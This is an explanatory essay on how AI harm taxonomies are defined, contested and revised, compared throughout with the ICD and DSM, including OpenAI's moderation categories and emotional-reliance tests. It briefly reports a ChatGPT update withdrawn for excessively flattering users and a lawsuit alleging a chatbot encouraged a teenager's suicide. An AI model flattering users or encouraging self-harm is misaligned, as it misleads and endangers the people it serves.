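# How AI Harm Taxonomies Are Drawn, Contested and Revised

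## What harm taxonomies are, and why medicine is a useful comparison

A harm taxonomy is a structured list of named kinds of harm, each with a definition. AI companies use these lists to decide what to filter, and researchers use them to build safety tests. Regulators and the people who run incident databases use them to decide what to count and what companies must report. A harm without a category tends to go untested and uncounted. Most AI users never see these lists, but a small change to a category's definition can change what a chatbot will answer.

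Medicine has classified diseases for much longer than AI practice has classified harms. Statisticians and physicians have revised an international list of diseases since the 1890s, and American psychiatrists have argued over their own manual since 1952. This history includes disputes over category boundaries, tables for converting between versions, and statistics that jumped even though people's health had not changed. AI practice has a shorter history of most of these, though the comparison does not always hold.

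### Harm, hazard, risk and incident

Official definitions of these words differ slightly. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for committees that write safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk the same way.

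The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, added the term "AI incident". Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, apply it to an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

- harm to health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
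- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, including near misses. ISO and IEC distinguish the source of a harm from the event that can cause it, which they call a "hazardous event". The OECD's definition of "hazard" covers both.

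Suppose a pharmacy runs a chatbot that sometimes gives the adult dose of a painkiller when a parent asks about a child.

| What happens | ISO/IEC | OECD | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot has the fault, but no parent has asked yet | Hazard | AI hazard | No incident; a risk to assess |
| A parent gets the wrong dose and checks the packet in time | Hazardous event | AI hazard (near miss) | No serious incident |
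| The child is sick for a day and recovers | Harm | AI incident | Probably no serious incident |
| The child dies | Harm | Serious AI incident | Serious incident |

Risk has no row of its own because it combines estimates from all the rows: how many parents will ask, how many will not check, and how ill the children will get.

The definitions differ more when nobody is physically hurt. Suppose a hiring system unlawfully rejects one applicant because of her ethnicity. Under the ISO/IEC definition, this is arguably not a harm. The OECD would class it as an AI incident, but as a serious one only if the violation is itself serious. The AI Act, in its 2024 wording, treats any infringement, however minor, of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident.

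In practice people mix the terms up. In *Risks vs. Harms*, Pownall and Kanayama (2025) point to a Microsoft taxonomy that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. They also cite the International AI Safety Report, which described a taxonomy of harms from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents, as a taxonomy of hazards. Pownall and Kanayama both work with AIAAIC. They argue that talk of risk lets companies avoid answering for damage already done, but their examples are better evidence that people confuse the terms than that companies have this motive. They also describe risks as negative impacts that "will occur", which leaves out probability, an essential part of the standard definition.

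### Four places where the categories do work

Moderation schemes sort content into categories so that a company or app developer can decide whether to allow, flag or block a piece of text or an image. They usually do this with the help of a guard model, a classifier that checks prompts or outputs against the scheme's categories. Google's *Safety and content filters* lists four configurable categories for the Gemini models: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. OpenAI's moderation service has thirteen categories.

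In a safety benchmark, testers send a fixed set of prompts to a model, and a grader marks each response as acceptable or not. Each prompt usually belongs to a harm category, such as weapons or self-harm, so the model gets a score for each category. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has twelve such categories.

Incident databases sort events, and *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes two that work differently. At the AI Incident Database, people review each case before admitting it and then annotate it under several taxonomies. The OECD's monitor gathered its cases from established news outlets, so it missed events they didn't cover.

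Risk lists in laws and company frameworks classify harms that could happen. The AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, with significant effects on the EU market. The EU's code of practice for these models names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. MIT researchers counted at least 74 such frameworks and extracted 1,725 risks from them, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026).

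These four objects are hard to tell apart in the definitions. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) classified 174 categories from 17 lists by what their definitions describe. They coded 104 as describing the model's output, 25 the user's intent, and 15 the user's own state or the effect on the user. The other 30 were too vague to code. The figure of 104 is probably too high because it includes twelve OpenAI categories whose definitions describe kinds of content without specifying who wrote it, and OpenAI applies those categories to both user messages and model output.

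### From a written definition to a blocked message

Defining a harm category requires many decisions, as an invented example shows. A novelist using a writing app types, "My villain leaves a note on her windscreen that reads 'I will kill you'. Make it more frightening."

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of OpenAI's moderation system. Its violence category treated threats and support for violence as undesired, but not neutral depictions of violence in context. The paper notes that "I will kill you" gets the violence label, although it may be unobjectionable in fiction. OpenAI's current guide defines violence as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, and makes no exception for context. A novelist who contests the label on a villain's threat therefore has a weaker case under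 the current wording than under the older one.

Someone now has to write instructions for how labellers should rate fiction. Markov and colleagues found that imprecise instructions make labellers rely on their own judgment, which produces inconsistent labels that interfere with the model's training. So the team held regular calibration sessions on ambiguous cases and on disagreements between labellers and auditors, then rewrote the instructions with more examples. A rule for fictional threats would come from such a session, and the novelist would never see it.

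**Labelled examples.** Harmful messages are rare. In OpenAI's sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful content with threats. A random sample would contain almost none to learn from, so the team combined random messages with ones the existing model scored highly and ones it was least sure about. Models can also do the labelling. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for the languages of Singapore. Six people fluent in Singlish, the local English-based creole, labelled 50 examples. The researchers compared six language models with this panel and picked three to label all 1,341 Singlish examples by majority vote. If two of three such models label the villain's note violent, the final label is "violent" and doesn't show the dissenting vote.

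The trained guard model gives the message a score between 0 and 1 for each category. OpenAI's score is the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category, not a measure of how bad the content is. Google scores both probability and severity. In one sample from its documentation, a response scores 0.95 for the probability of being dangerous and 0.43 for severity.

The scores also vary by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports test results for each category as the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Sexual content reached 0.950, violence 0.875 and threatening harassment 0.637. Part of that spread may come from how common each category was in the test data, since the measure tends to be lower for rare categories. Still, whoever decided whether a threatening note counts as "violence" or "threatening harassment"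 also affected how reliably the system would catch it.

Google lets developers set its filter's threshold to block at low, medium or high scores. In a test in its documentation, the developer picks the strictest setting, tells the model to be as mean as possible, and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The filter blocked the answer as harassment, with medium probability and medium severity. It would have let the answer through if set to block only high scores, or if left at the default, which is "off" for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, though another part of the same documentation still gives the default as "medium".

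**Action.** The developer decides what happens when a score exceeds the threshold. OpenAI tells developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions, and warns that even a refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content. The writing app could hide the novelist's request, send it to a human reviewer, count it against the account, or do nothing.

### The ICD and the DSM

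The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) began in 1893 as a list of causes of death. The World Health Organization took it over with the sixth revision in 1948 (Petretto, Mura and colleagues, *What is in a name?*, 2025). The current version, the eleventh, took effect in 2022. Countries use the ICD to code death certificates and hospital records, which lets researchers compare deaths from heart disease in Japan with those in Brazil.

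The Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM) belongs to the American Psychiatric Association, a professional body. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016) describes the five official systems it replaced, which were used by the asylums, the Army, the Navy, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the American Prison Association. The psychiatric association sent a draft to 520 psychiatrists, heard back from 241, and published the first edition in 1952. New editions followed in 1968, 1980, 1994 and 2013, with smaller revisions in 1987, 2000 and 2022. The first two editions were mainly tools for gathering statistics. The 1980 edition, DSM-III, introduced explicit criteria for each disorder, and clinicians and researchers have worked from such criteria since.

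Changes to a diagnostic manual can change the statistics. The 1952 manual allowed each patient only one diagnosis at a time, to keep population counts clean. The 1968 edition dropped that limit. In 1987 the editors removed a hierarchy in which some diagnoses excluded others. According to Surís and colleagues, surveys then found sharply more people with several disorders, although the patients had not changed.

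A patient's treatment also depends on the diagnostic label. Around 1970, researchers investigated why New York hospitals reported much more schizophrenia and much less manic-depressive illness than London hospitals. They interviewed patients in a standard way, rated videotapes and reviewed case records. Most of the gap came from how doctors diagnosed patients. London doctors would have given many of New York's schizophrenia patients a diagnosis of manic-depressive illness instead. This was a difference in doctors' habits more than in wording, but it mattered to patients because the two illnesses call for different treatments.

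American hospitals also use a national version of the ICD for billing. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, uses these codes to place each patient in a group, and it pays for most hospital stays at a rate that depends on the group. Splitting or merging codes can therefore change what a hospital earns for the same care.

Medicine developed working categories of mental disorders without first agreeing on what a mental disorder is, and argued about the concept later. The first two editions of the DSM offered no general definition. Petretto and colleagues reviewed 64 papers from the last fifty years and concluded that an agreed definition is still far off. AI developers are categorizing harms in much the same way, without first agreeing on what "harm" means.

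### Classification as infrastructure

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star gave the general account of such effects in their 1999 book *Sorting Things Out*, which has the ICD as one of its main cases. They argue that a classification is infrastructure, like plumbing. People build forms, budgets and software on top of it, then stop noticing it until something breaks. They also argue that every category makes some things visible to an institution while leaving others out of sight. One of their cases is a standard list of nursing tasks, which researchers in Iowa drew up so that hospitals would record work they had long overlooked. The list let hospitals count nursing work, but it also gave managers a new way to supervise nurses and cut costs.

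The novelist's message is a good example of this. If the guard model flags it, the log records "violence: true" but has no field to show that the message is fiction, so anyone who later counts violent messages on the platform will include hers.

The argument applies less well to AI harm taxonomies that few people use. The ICD is hard to change because so much depends on it, whereas a research group can invent a taxonomy for one paper and drop it in the next. The argument applies best to taxonomies that others have built on, as is starting to happen with the MLCommons list. *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark that follows the list, notes that developers of safeguards and safety datasets have adopted it, while many organisations keep their own definitions.

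### Where AI differs from medicine

AI has dozens of competing harm lists, whereas medicine has a few dominant manuals. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found at least ten labelling schemes that do not correspond to one another, ranging from a three-class hate scale to a hierarchy of twelve hazards. To compare the datasets, the researchers had to map every scheme onto six categories of their own, which they call "a documented judgment, not a measurement". American psychiatry was in a somewhat similar position when it had five official systems, so some of the disorder in AI may be only because the field is young. But psychiatry had a professional association with the standing to publish one manual for everybody, and it is hard to name a body with that standing in AI.

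The other difference is who writes the lists. At least eight of the 17 that Egal and Taskin audited come from companies that build AI models: three from Google and one each from Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic. Companies have an advantage because they can see how people use their models; outsiders could not have produced OpenAI's figures on how rare self-harm prompts are. Medicine is not free of self-interest either. When a draft of DSM-III called mental disorders a subset of medical disorders, the American Psychological Association objected because the phrase might have reserved treatment for physicians, and the psychiatrists removed it. But psychiatrists do not create the disorders they classify, whereas a company that writes the harm list for its own model decides which of its product's failures to name.

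## How a harm becomes a named category

Before a company can put a failure on its list, somebody has to notice the failure and object to it. Sociologists of law have studied this early stage because most injuries never reach a court. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat split it into three steps in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1981). First, people come to see an experience as an injury ("naming"). Then they hold somebody else responsible and think something could be done about it ("blaming"). Finally, they take the grievance to that party and ask for a remedy ("claiming").

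Felstiner and colleagues give the example of asbestosis. Shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. The illness became grounds for compensation only when they stopped seeing it as a normal part of the job. Most grievances disappear early, because people don't see the injury as an injury or complain only to friends. Felstiner and colleagues therefore suggest that naming an injury may matter more than anything that happens later.

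To get onto a list, a harm also needs a sponsor, a person or body with the authority to change the list. Its definition must be clear enough that two people reading the same case will usually agree on whether it fits.

Suppose a man talks to a chatbot for five hours a day and has stopped seeing his friends. He may enjoy it and see no harm. If he does see harm, he may blame himself. If he blames the chatbot and writes to the company, a support worker may treat his message as a single complaint. For such messages to become a category, someone has to see many of them and have a say in what the company tests for.

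Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981), in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, note that in practice the three steps blur into each other, and that many unnoticed injuries will never enter anyone's data. Counting these injuries is also hard in principle. As Felstiner and colleagues explain, a researcher can impose a definition of injury and miss some cases, or let people use their own definitions and count different things together. People who build AI incident databases face the same choice.

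The model fits AI less well in one respect. An AI company can search its users' conversations, so it may find a pattern before any user has complained.

### Criminal law and company policy

Some categories cover material that is already criminal. OpenAI's moderation service has a category for sexual content involving minors, and the law also affects how developers may use it. OpenAI tells them never to submit known child sexual abuse material, and not to send suspected material to the ordinary moderation model. Approved organisations can use a separate image classifier. The ordinary model checks only text for this category, so an image submitted alone always scores 0, whether or not it is safe.

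The law also affected the adult categories. In the 2022 scheme that Markov and colleagues describe, one subcategory covers sexual activities that could be illegal in real life. According to a footnote, this mapped most closely to US law, although developers elsewhere also use the service.

Other categories start in a company's own rules. When OpenAI launched its moderation service, *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described the service's targets as content that the company's policy already prohibited. Those rules change as the products change. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) attributes its revisions to user feedback, product changes, regulation and enforcement priorities. The update added rules on cybersecurity and on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) after Anthropic had released its own agents.

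### What 24 policies had in common

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* is the most detailed comparison of government and company rules on AI risk. It covers eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 company policies from nine AI developers. Researchers read every document line by line and recorded each risk it mentioned. They did not use language models for this, in case the models invented risks.

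The researchers then merged entries that meant the same thing. OpenAI, for example, banned tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional, while Google's policy for its Gemma models banned unlicensed professional practice. They recorded legal, medical and financial advice as shared risks, and kept accounting and government services as separate entries because only Google named them. This left 314 narrow categories, which the researchers grouped into 45 broader ones, then 16, then four.

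The figure of 314 categories makes the policies look more detailed than they are. The researchers produced 132 of the categories by combining terms from the policies, which don't necessarily name each combination. They paired each kind of privacy violation with each type of sensitive data, which gave 72 categories, and each discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, which gave the other 60.

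The researchers sorted the company documents into 13 sets, checked which of the 45 broader categories each set mentioned, and found little overlap between companies.

| Category | Sets or companies that mention it |
|---|---|
| Harassment; other unlawful activities; two privacy categories | All 13 sets |
| Celebrating suffering; monetised sexual content; child sexual abuse content | 12 sets |
| Offensive language; disrupting social order; unfair market practices; fraudulent schemes | Only DeepSeek and Baidu |
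| Non-consensual nudity | Only Stability AI |
| Deterring democratic participation | Only OpenAI, in its 2024 policy |
| Disempowering workers | None |

Even when every company names a category, they define it differently. The researchers found 11 kinds of harassment across the policies, and no company covered more than six. The true overlap is probably smaller, because the researchers left out Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and 01.AI, whose policies were too general to analyse.

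Companies seem to name the harms that their products make obvious or their governments regulate. Stability AI makes image generators, so fake nudes are an obvious problem for it. DeepSeek and Baidu operate in China, where rules for generative AI cover 20 of the 45 categories, and each company's policies included more than 90% of those 20. This suggests that the law shaped their policies, although a comparison at one point in time can't prove it. But *AIR 2024* says that Chinese efforts to make companies avoid risks such as "subverting state power" amount to censorship.

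Governments' categories also overlapped only partly. The paper gives the number common to all three jurisdictions as seven, but then lists ten. It identifies 23 categories across the EU's AI Act and data protection regulation, but only seven have mandatory requirements in the AI Act. Harm to workers appeared only in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

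*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a related safety benchmark, uses the same four-level hierarchy of policy categories to test models. Prohibitions that companies wrote for their terms of service therefore now also help determine how researchers score models.

### Academic lists

In 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), probably the most influential early list. It has six areas:

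- discrimination, exclusion and toxicity
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation
- malicious uses
- harms from human-computer interaction
- automation, access and environmental harms

The researchers meant the list to identify problems before they happened. They drew on earlier literature and added some risks based on their own expertise, so they could include a risk even if no one had been harmed or had complained.

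*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, by Renee Shelby and colleagues (2022; presented at a conference in 2023), reviews computing papers about harm and sorts the harms they describe into five types. Researchers had studied two of these in the most depth: representational harms, such as demeaning stereotypes, and allocative harms, such as unfairly denying somebody a loan. They had probably described other harms too little, and a taxonomy based on published research can't include much that researchers haven't yet studied.

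Academic lists also influence each other. *The AI risk repository* (2024) started from an updated version of Weidinger's framework to sort hundreds of risks. The MIT researchers chose it partly because it and related papers were among the most cited in their review, and partly because its categories recurred in other lists. This is a sensible way to choose a framework, but it gives an early list an advantage over later ones that might be better. The researchers then had to turn Weidinger's descriptions into coding rules and revise the categories over several rounds.

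Academic lists have had less visible influence on filters. Markov and colleagues cite Weidinger's work, but say that little of this research dealt with deployed products. Their five categories were sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with nothing on misinformation or the environment. A filter that checks one message at a time can't measure the energy used to train a model, and it can't easily tell whether a claim is true.

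The field has divided along similar lines. *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, a catalogue kept by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), lists 26 taxonomies. Seven of its descriptions mention self-harm and five mention cyberattacks or cyberwarfare, but none mentions both. The seven taxonomies that cover self-harm mostly come from people who filter or test content, and the other five from people who worry about catastrophes.

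### How OpenAI's moderation list grew

OpenAI's moderation list is a useful case because the company has published several versions of it.

| Date | Categories | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 7 | Launch with sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, plus severe forms of the first three |
| Before September 2024 | 11 | Harassment, threatening harassment, self-harm intent and self-harm instructions |
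| September 2024 | 13 | "Illicit" and "illicit/violent" |
| June 2026 | 13 | No change |

The 2022 model could predict eight categories, but OpenAI withheld one of them, harassment, from developers. In a footnote to the paper, it described the category as "under further improvement". Harassment scored 0.619 on the paper's public test set, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.970 for sexual content. Low accuracy can't be the whole reason for withholding it, because OpenAI released the graphic violence category, which scored 0.606. Perhaps the company expected complaints if it flagged rude messages by mistake, or perhaps developers needed a violence filter more urgently.

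Markov and colleagues found that splitting categories into subcategories greatly reduced disagreement among the people labelling examples. Some of the list's divisions therefore exist partly to help labellers and partly to separate greater harms from lesser ones.

OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced the category "illicit", which covers advice on how to commit wrongdoing, such as "how to shoplift". A second new category, "illicit/violent", covers such advice when it involves violence. The announcement mentions that moderation systems now handle more, and more varied, content than in 2022, but gives no specific reason for adding these two categories. Chatbots are a likely reason. The 2022 categories resemble the rules of a social network, where the main worry is what people post. A chatbot can also answer questions, so instructions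 for a crime become a bigger problem.

The list has not grown since, even though OpenAI has identified new harms. The 13 categories that OpenAI documented in June 2026 do not include emotional reliance on a chatbot, which the company added to its safety tests in autumn 2025.

### Emotional reliance and mental health emergencies

Researchers had described emotional reliance long before any company tested for it. In a 2021 list of language model risks, Weidinger and colleagues warned that people who treat a chatbot as human may rely on it too much. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published an analysis of millions of ChatGPT conversations and a four-week trial with almost 1,000 people. Participants who used the chatbot more each day also tended to report more loneliness and dependence, though this correlation may arise because lonely people use chatbots more.

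Publicity increased the pressure in 2025. In April OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and later admitted that none of its release tests had tracked this behaviour. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI disputes this. A mother in Florida had brought a similar case against another chatbot company, Character.AI, in 2024. In Felstiner and colleagues' terms, these parents were blaming and claiming on behalf of children who had died.

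OpenAI set out its response in an October 2025 post, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The company had defined the problem conversations and what made an answer good or bad, then reviewed these definitions with outside experts. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated responses or gave advice. OpenAI also published estimates of how common three kinds of conversation were.

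| Conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs) |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that conversations this rare are hard to detect and that the estimates could change considerably. The clinicians who rated whether responses were acceptable agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Because the company published a single estimate, outsiders could not tell whether the problem was growing.

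The company then added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. The emotional reliance category covers people whose attachment to a chatbot seems to come at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It does not include ordinary affection for a chatbot.

Some people whom the category might describe did not want help. When OpenAI replaced an older model, GPT-4o, in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a companion, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. According to OpenAI, the consultation relied on clinicians. Clinicians can judge whether a response is safe for someone in a crisis, but they have less standing to decide how attached a healthy adult should be to a chatbot.

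The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but they can't have started it, since the research was under way before Raine's parents sued.

### A rule against cruelty to a chatbot

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, as CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports. The rule, which took effect on 12 November, protects models that may not be able to suffer. Anthropic says it applies only in extreme cases, when users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research are exempt.

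In this case the enforcement tool came before the rule. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) traces the tool to August 2025, when Anthropic let two Claude models end persistently abusive conversations as part of its research on model welfare, the question of whether an AI system's own interests might matter. Anthropic has never published how often the models do this. *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that ending the chat remains the main enforcement and that the company has not confirmed whether repeat offenders could lose their accounts. *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) notes that the policy does not explicitly mention bans.

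The argument for the rule rests on uncertainty about whether Claude is conscious. Nobody has established that it is, but Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, put the chance for then-current models at about 15% in 2025. If that is even roughly right, the rule seems a reasonable precaution because it affects very few users. Critics reject the premise that AI could be conscious, and Goa cites public dismissals of the idea by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, and Pope Leo XIV. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) describes a wider backlash over user control and whether companies should treat software like a person.

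The definition is hard to test, whether or not models are conscious. Anthropic has given no threshold for "sustained", and "needless" depends on the user's motives, which a transcript may not show. The targeted model also makes the first judgment, because it decides when to end the chat.

The rule is also hard to reconcile with the standard definition of harm, which covers people, property and the environment. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* gave its purpose as preventing "real-world harm". Whether cruelty to a model counts depends on whether models can be harmed, which Anthropic leaves open.

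### Post-traumatic stress disorder

Psychiatry has a well-documented case of a category that people campaigned for. The 1952 DSM had a diagnosis called "gross stress reaction" for people who broke down after combat or disaster. The editors dropped it in 1968, while American soldiers were fighting in Vietnam. When veterans came home with nightmares and sudden rages, doctors had no diagnosis that fitted well. When a patient told Sarah Haley, a social worker at a Boston veterans' hospital, about a massacre by his unit, her colleagues were ready to label him a paranoid schizophrenic.

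From 1970, antiwar veterans in New York met in discussion groups with two psychiatrists, Chaim Shatan and Robert Jay Lifton. Shatan wrote about a "post-Vietnam syndrome" in the *New York Times* in 1972. *PTSD in DSM-III* (1990), by the sociologist Wilbur Scott, describes what followed. Robert Spitzer, who led the revision of the DSM, psychiatry's diagnostic manual, at first saw no need for a combat diagnosis and asked the campaigners for evidence. They collected case histories and joined forces with researchers who had studied concentration camp survivors and burn victims. As a result, the diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder that entered DSM-III in 1980 applied to any event that would distress almost anyone. The manual listed military combat as one example, alongside others such as rape and natural disasters.

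Supporters of adding post-traumatic stress disorder to DSM-III argued that very different events produced similar symptoms, and that patients were getting the wrong diagnoses and treatment. Opponents replied that existing diagnoses, such as depression and alcoholism, already covered Vietnam veterans. The new diagnosis fit poorly in DSM-III, which tried to define disorders by symptoms rather than causes. In 2001 the psychiatrist Derek Summerfield argued in the *British Medical Journal* that the diagnosis turned the ordinary suffering of war into an illness.

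The large surveys came after 1980, so they could not have persuaded the committee that year. A study ordered by Congress found in the late 1980s that about 15% of men who had served in Vietnam had PTSD at the time. A 2006 reanalysis lowered this to about 9% after checking combat exposure against military records and requiring more serious impairment. Many veterans were clearly ill by either figure.

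### Gaming disorder

Gaming disorder entered the ICD without a comparable campaign by patients. In 2013 the DSM listed "internet gaming disorder" only as a condition for further study. The World Health Organization began holding meetings of clinicians and researchers in 2014, and in 2019 the World Health Assembly adopted a new ICD that included gaming disorder as a diagnosis. The definition requires impaired control over gaming, giving gaming priority over other interests and daily activities, and continued gaming despite harm. The pattern must seriously impair the person's life and normally last at least a year.

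Supporters argued that patients were already asking for treatment, especially in East Asia, and that clinics needed a diagnosis to treat them, train staff and fund research. They also pointed out that the impairment requirement excludes people who just play a lot.

In a 2017 open letter, Espen Aarseth and more than 20 other researchers objected that the existing studies were poor and that the criteria relied too heavily on those for gambling and drug addiction. They also said that researchers did not agree on the symptoms, and they feared that a diagnosis would stigmatise millions of healthy players. If someone games excessively to cope with depression, the new label might distract doctors from the depression. The games industry also opposed the category, for commercial reasons.

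The dispute was partly about how much evidence to require and what that evidence needed to show. In a 2017 survey study, Andrew Przybylski and colleagues estimated that between 0.3% and 1% of the general population might meet the DSM's proposed criteria for internet gaming disorder. Supporters could take this as a sign that the criteria did not include most players. But the estimate could not settle whether the condition is a separate disorder, and the same study found no clear link between meeting the criteria and worse health.

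OpenAI's category of emotional reliance closely resembles gaming disorder. Both describe an ordinary activity that becomes a problem when it crowds out the rest of a person's life. The objections to gaming disorder also apply to emotional reliance, since heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of loneliness more than a cause. But a diagnosis goes on a patient's record and may entitle the patient to treatment, whereas OpenAI's category is a standard for the chatbot's answers, and the user may never learn that it applied.

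### Evidence, advocacy or institutional need

In most of these cases, the category got onto a list more because an institution needed it than because of the evidence. OpenAI needed a filter for content it had already banned. Clinics needed a code for patients with gaming problems. The US Veterans Administration needed a diagnosis so that it could treat and compensate veterans, although that need affected the decision only after a long campaign. Advocacy had the most influence in the case of post-traumatic stress disorder, and it probably also influenced OpenAI through the lawsuits.

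Emotional reliance has the strongest evidence behind it. OpenAI had a trial and usage data before it changed its tests, which is more evidence than the DSM-III committee had in the late 1970s, though outsiders can't check most of OpenAI's data. Anthropic's rule has the weakest evidence, since the company adopted it without first settling whether there is a victim.

One weakness of this conclusion is that nearly all of these harms made it onto a list, and those that didn't leave few records. Disempowering workers is one of the few visible failures. Unions and researchers had complained about algorithmic surveillance at work for years, so the harm had both evidence and advocates, and a presidential order included it for a time. But AI companies sell to employers, and none of the nine developers in *AIR 2024* had put it in a policy.

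## Who decides, and by what procedure

The bodies with the authority to add harms to a list work very differently. The American Psychiatric Association spent more than a decade on DSM-5, the 2013 edition of its diagnostic manual, while a few members of an MLCommons working group drafted their first hazard list in ten weeks.

The table compares five procedures on the same points. The last column covers OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which lists the severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, that the company checks for before releasing a model.

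| | DSM-5 | ICD-11 | MLCommons hazard list | EU code of practice | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the members | The psychiatric association | The WHO and its member countries | Volunteers join | The EU's AI Office picks the chairs | OpenAI |
| Who decides | The task force votes, then the board | The WHO, on advice from committees; member countries adopt a full revision | The working group, by consensus | The chairs write the text; the Commission and member countries assess it | OpenAI's leadership |
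| Evidence | Literature reviews; field trials of 23 disorders | A written case with references | At least one of three criteria | A fit with the AI Act's definition of systemic risk | Five criteria |
| Published reasons | Some, but not the scientific reviewers' reports | Proposals and comments, online | Criteria and definitions | The chairs' notes on each draft | Short explanations |
| How to object | Comment on drafts; later, file a proposal | File a proposal | Join the group or send an email | Comment on drafts; refuse to sign | No formal route |

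### How psychiatrists revised the DSM

The psychiatric association announced the DSM-5 task force in 2007. Escobar, one of its 24 members, later described the process in *An insider's view of the new diagnostic and statistical manual* (2013). Task force members led work groups on families of disorders, such as addictions or anxiety. Escobar counts 16 of these groups, although the published manual lists 13.

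A work group reviewed the research, tried to reach consensus and drafted a proposal. One committee then graded the science behind it, and another graded its likely effects on clinics and public health. The task force discussed and voted on each proposal, and the association's board made the final decision. More than 400 people took part.

In December 2012 the board kept the old criteria for personality disorders instead of adopting the work group's replacement, which it moved to Section III, a part of the manual for ideas that need more research.

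The association also let outsiders comment on drafts, which it posted online three times between 2010 and 2012, and received more than 13,000 comments. Bredström (2017), in *Culture and Context in Mental Health Diagnosing*, criticises the manual's treatment of culture but calls the revision "in many ways an open and democratic process". She notes that the comments and the field trials, in which clinicians tried the new criteria on patients, were important for the final version.

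One proposal that changed was "attenuated psychosis syndrome", a diagnosis for people with mild symptoms that might develop into psychosis. Critics feared that doctors would give antipsychotic drugs to teenagers who would never have become ill. The field trials included too few such patients to show whether doctors could agree on the diagnosis, and the proposal went into Section III.

The procedure was worse at coordinating the groups. The task force wanted doctors to rate the severity of symptoms on scales as well as decide whether a patient had a disorder. Bredström cites interviews by the sociologist Owen Whooley, who found that the task force gave the groups too much freedom to design their own scales. The scales did not fit together, and most of the manual stayed as it was.

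### Drug company money

A new diagnosis can create a market for a drug, so researchers have looked at who pays the people on these panels. Lisa Cosgrove, Sheldon Krimsky and colleagues published the first large study in 2006. They searched journal disclosures, patents and other records for the 170 people who worked on DSM-IV (1994) and its 2000 revision. They found that 95 of the 170 people (56%) had at least one financial tie to a drug company, including every member of the panels on mood disorders and on schizophrenia.

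For DSM-5 the association required members to disclose their ties to industry. It also capped their industry income at $10,000 a year and their shares in drug companies at $50,000. Unrestricted research grants did not count towards the limit. In 2012 Cosgrove and Krimsky read the published disclosures and found that 69% of the task force had ties to industry, compared with 57% for DSM-IV. The figure was 67% for the mood disorders panel, 83% for psychotic disorders and 100% for sleep disorders.

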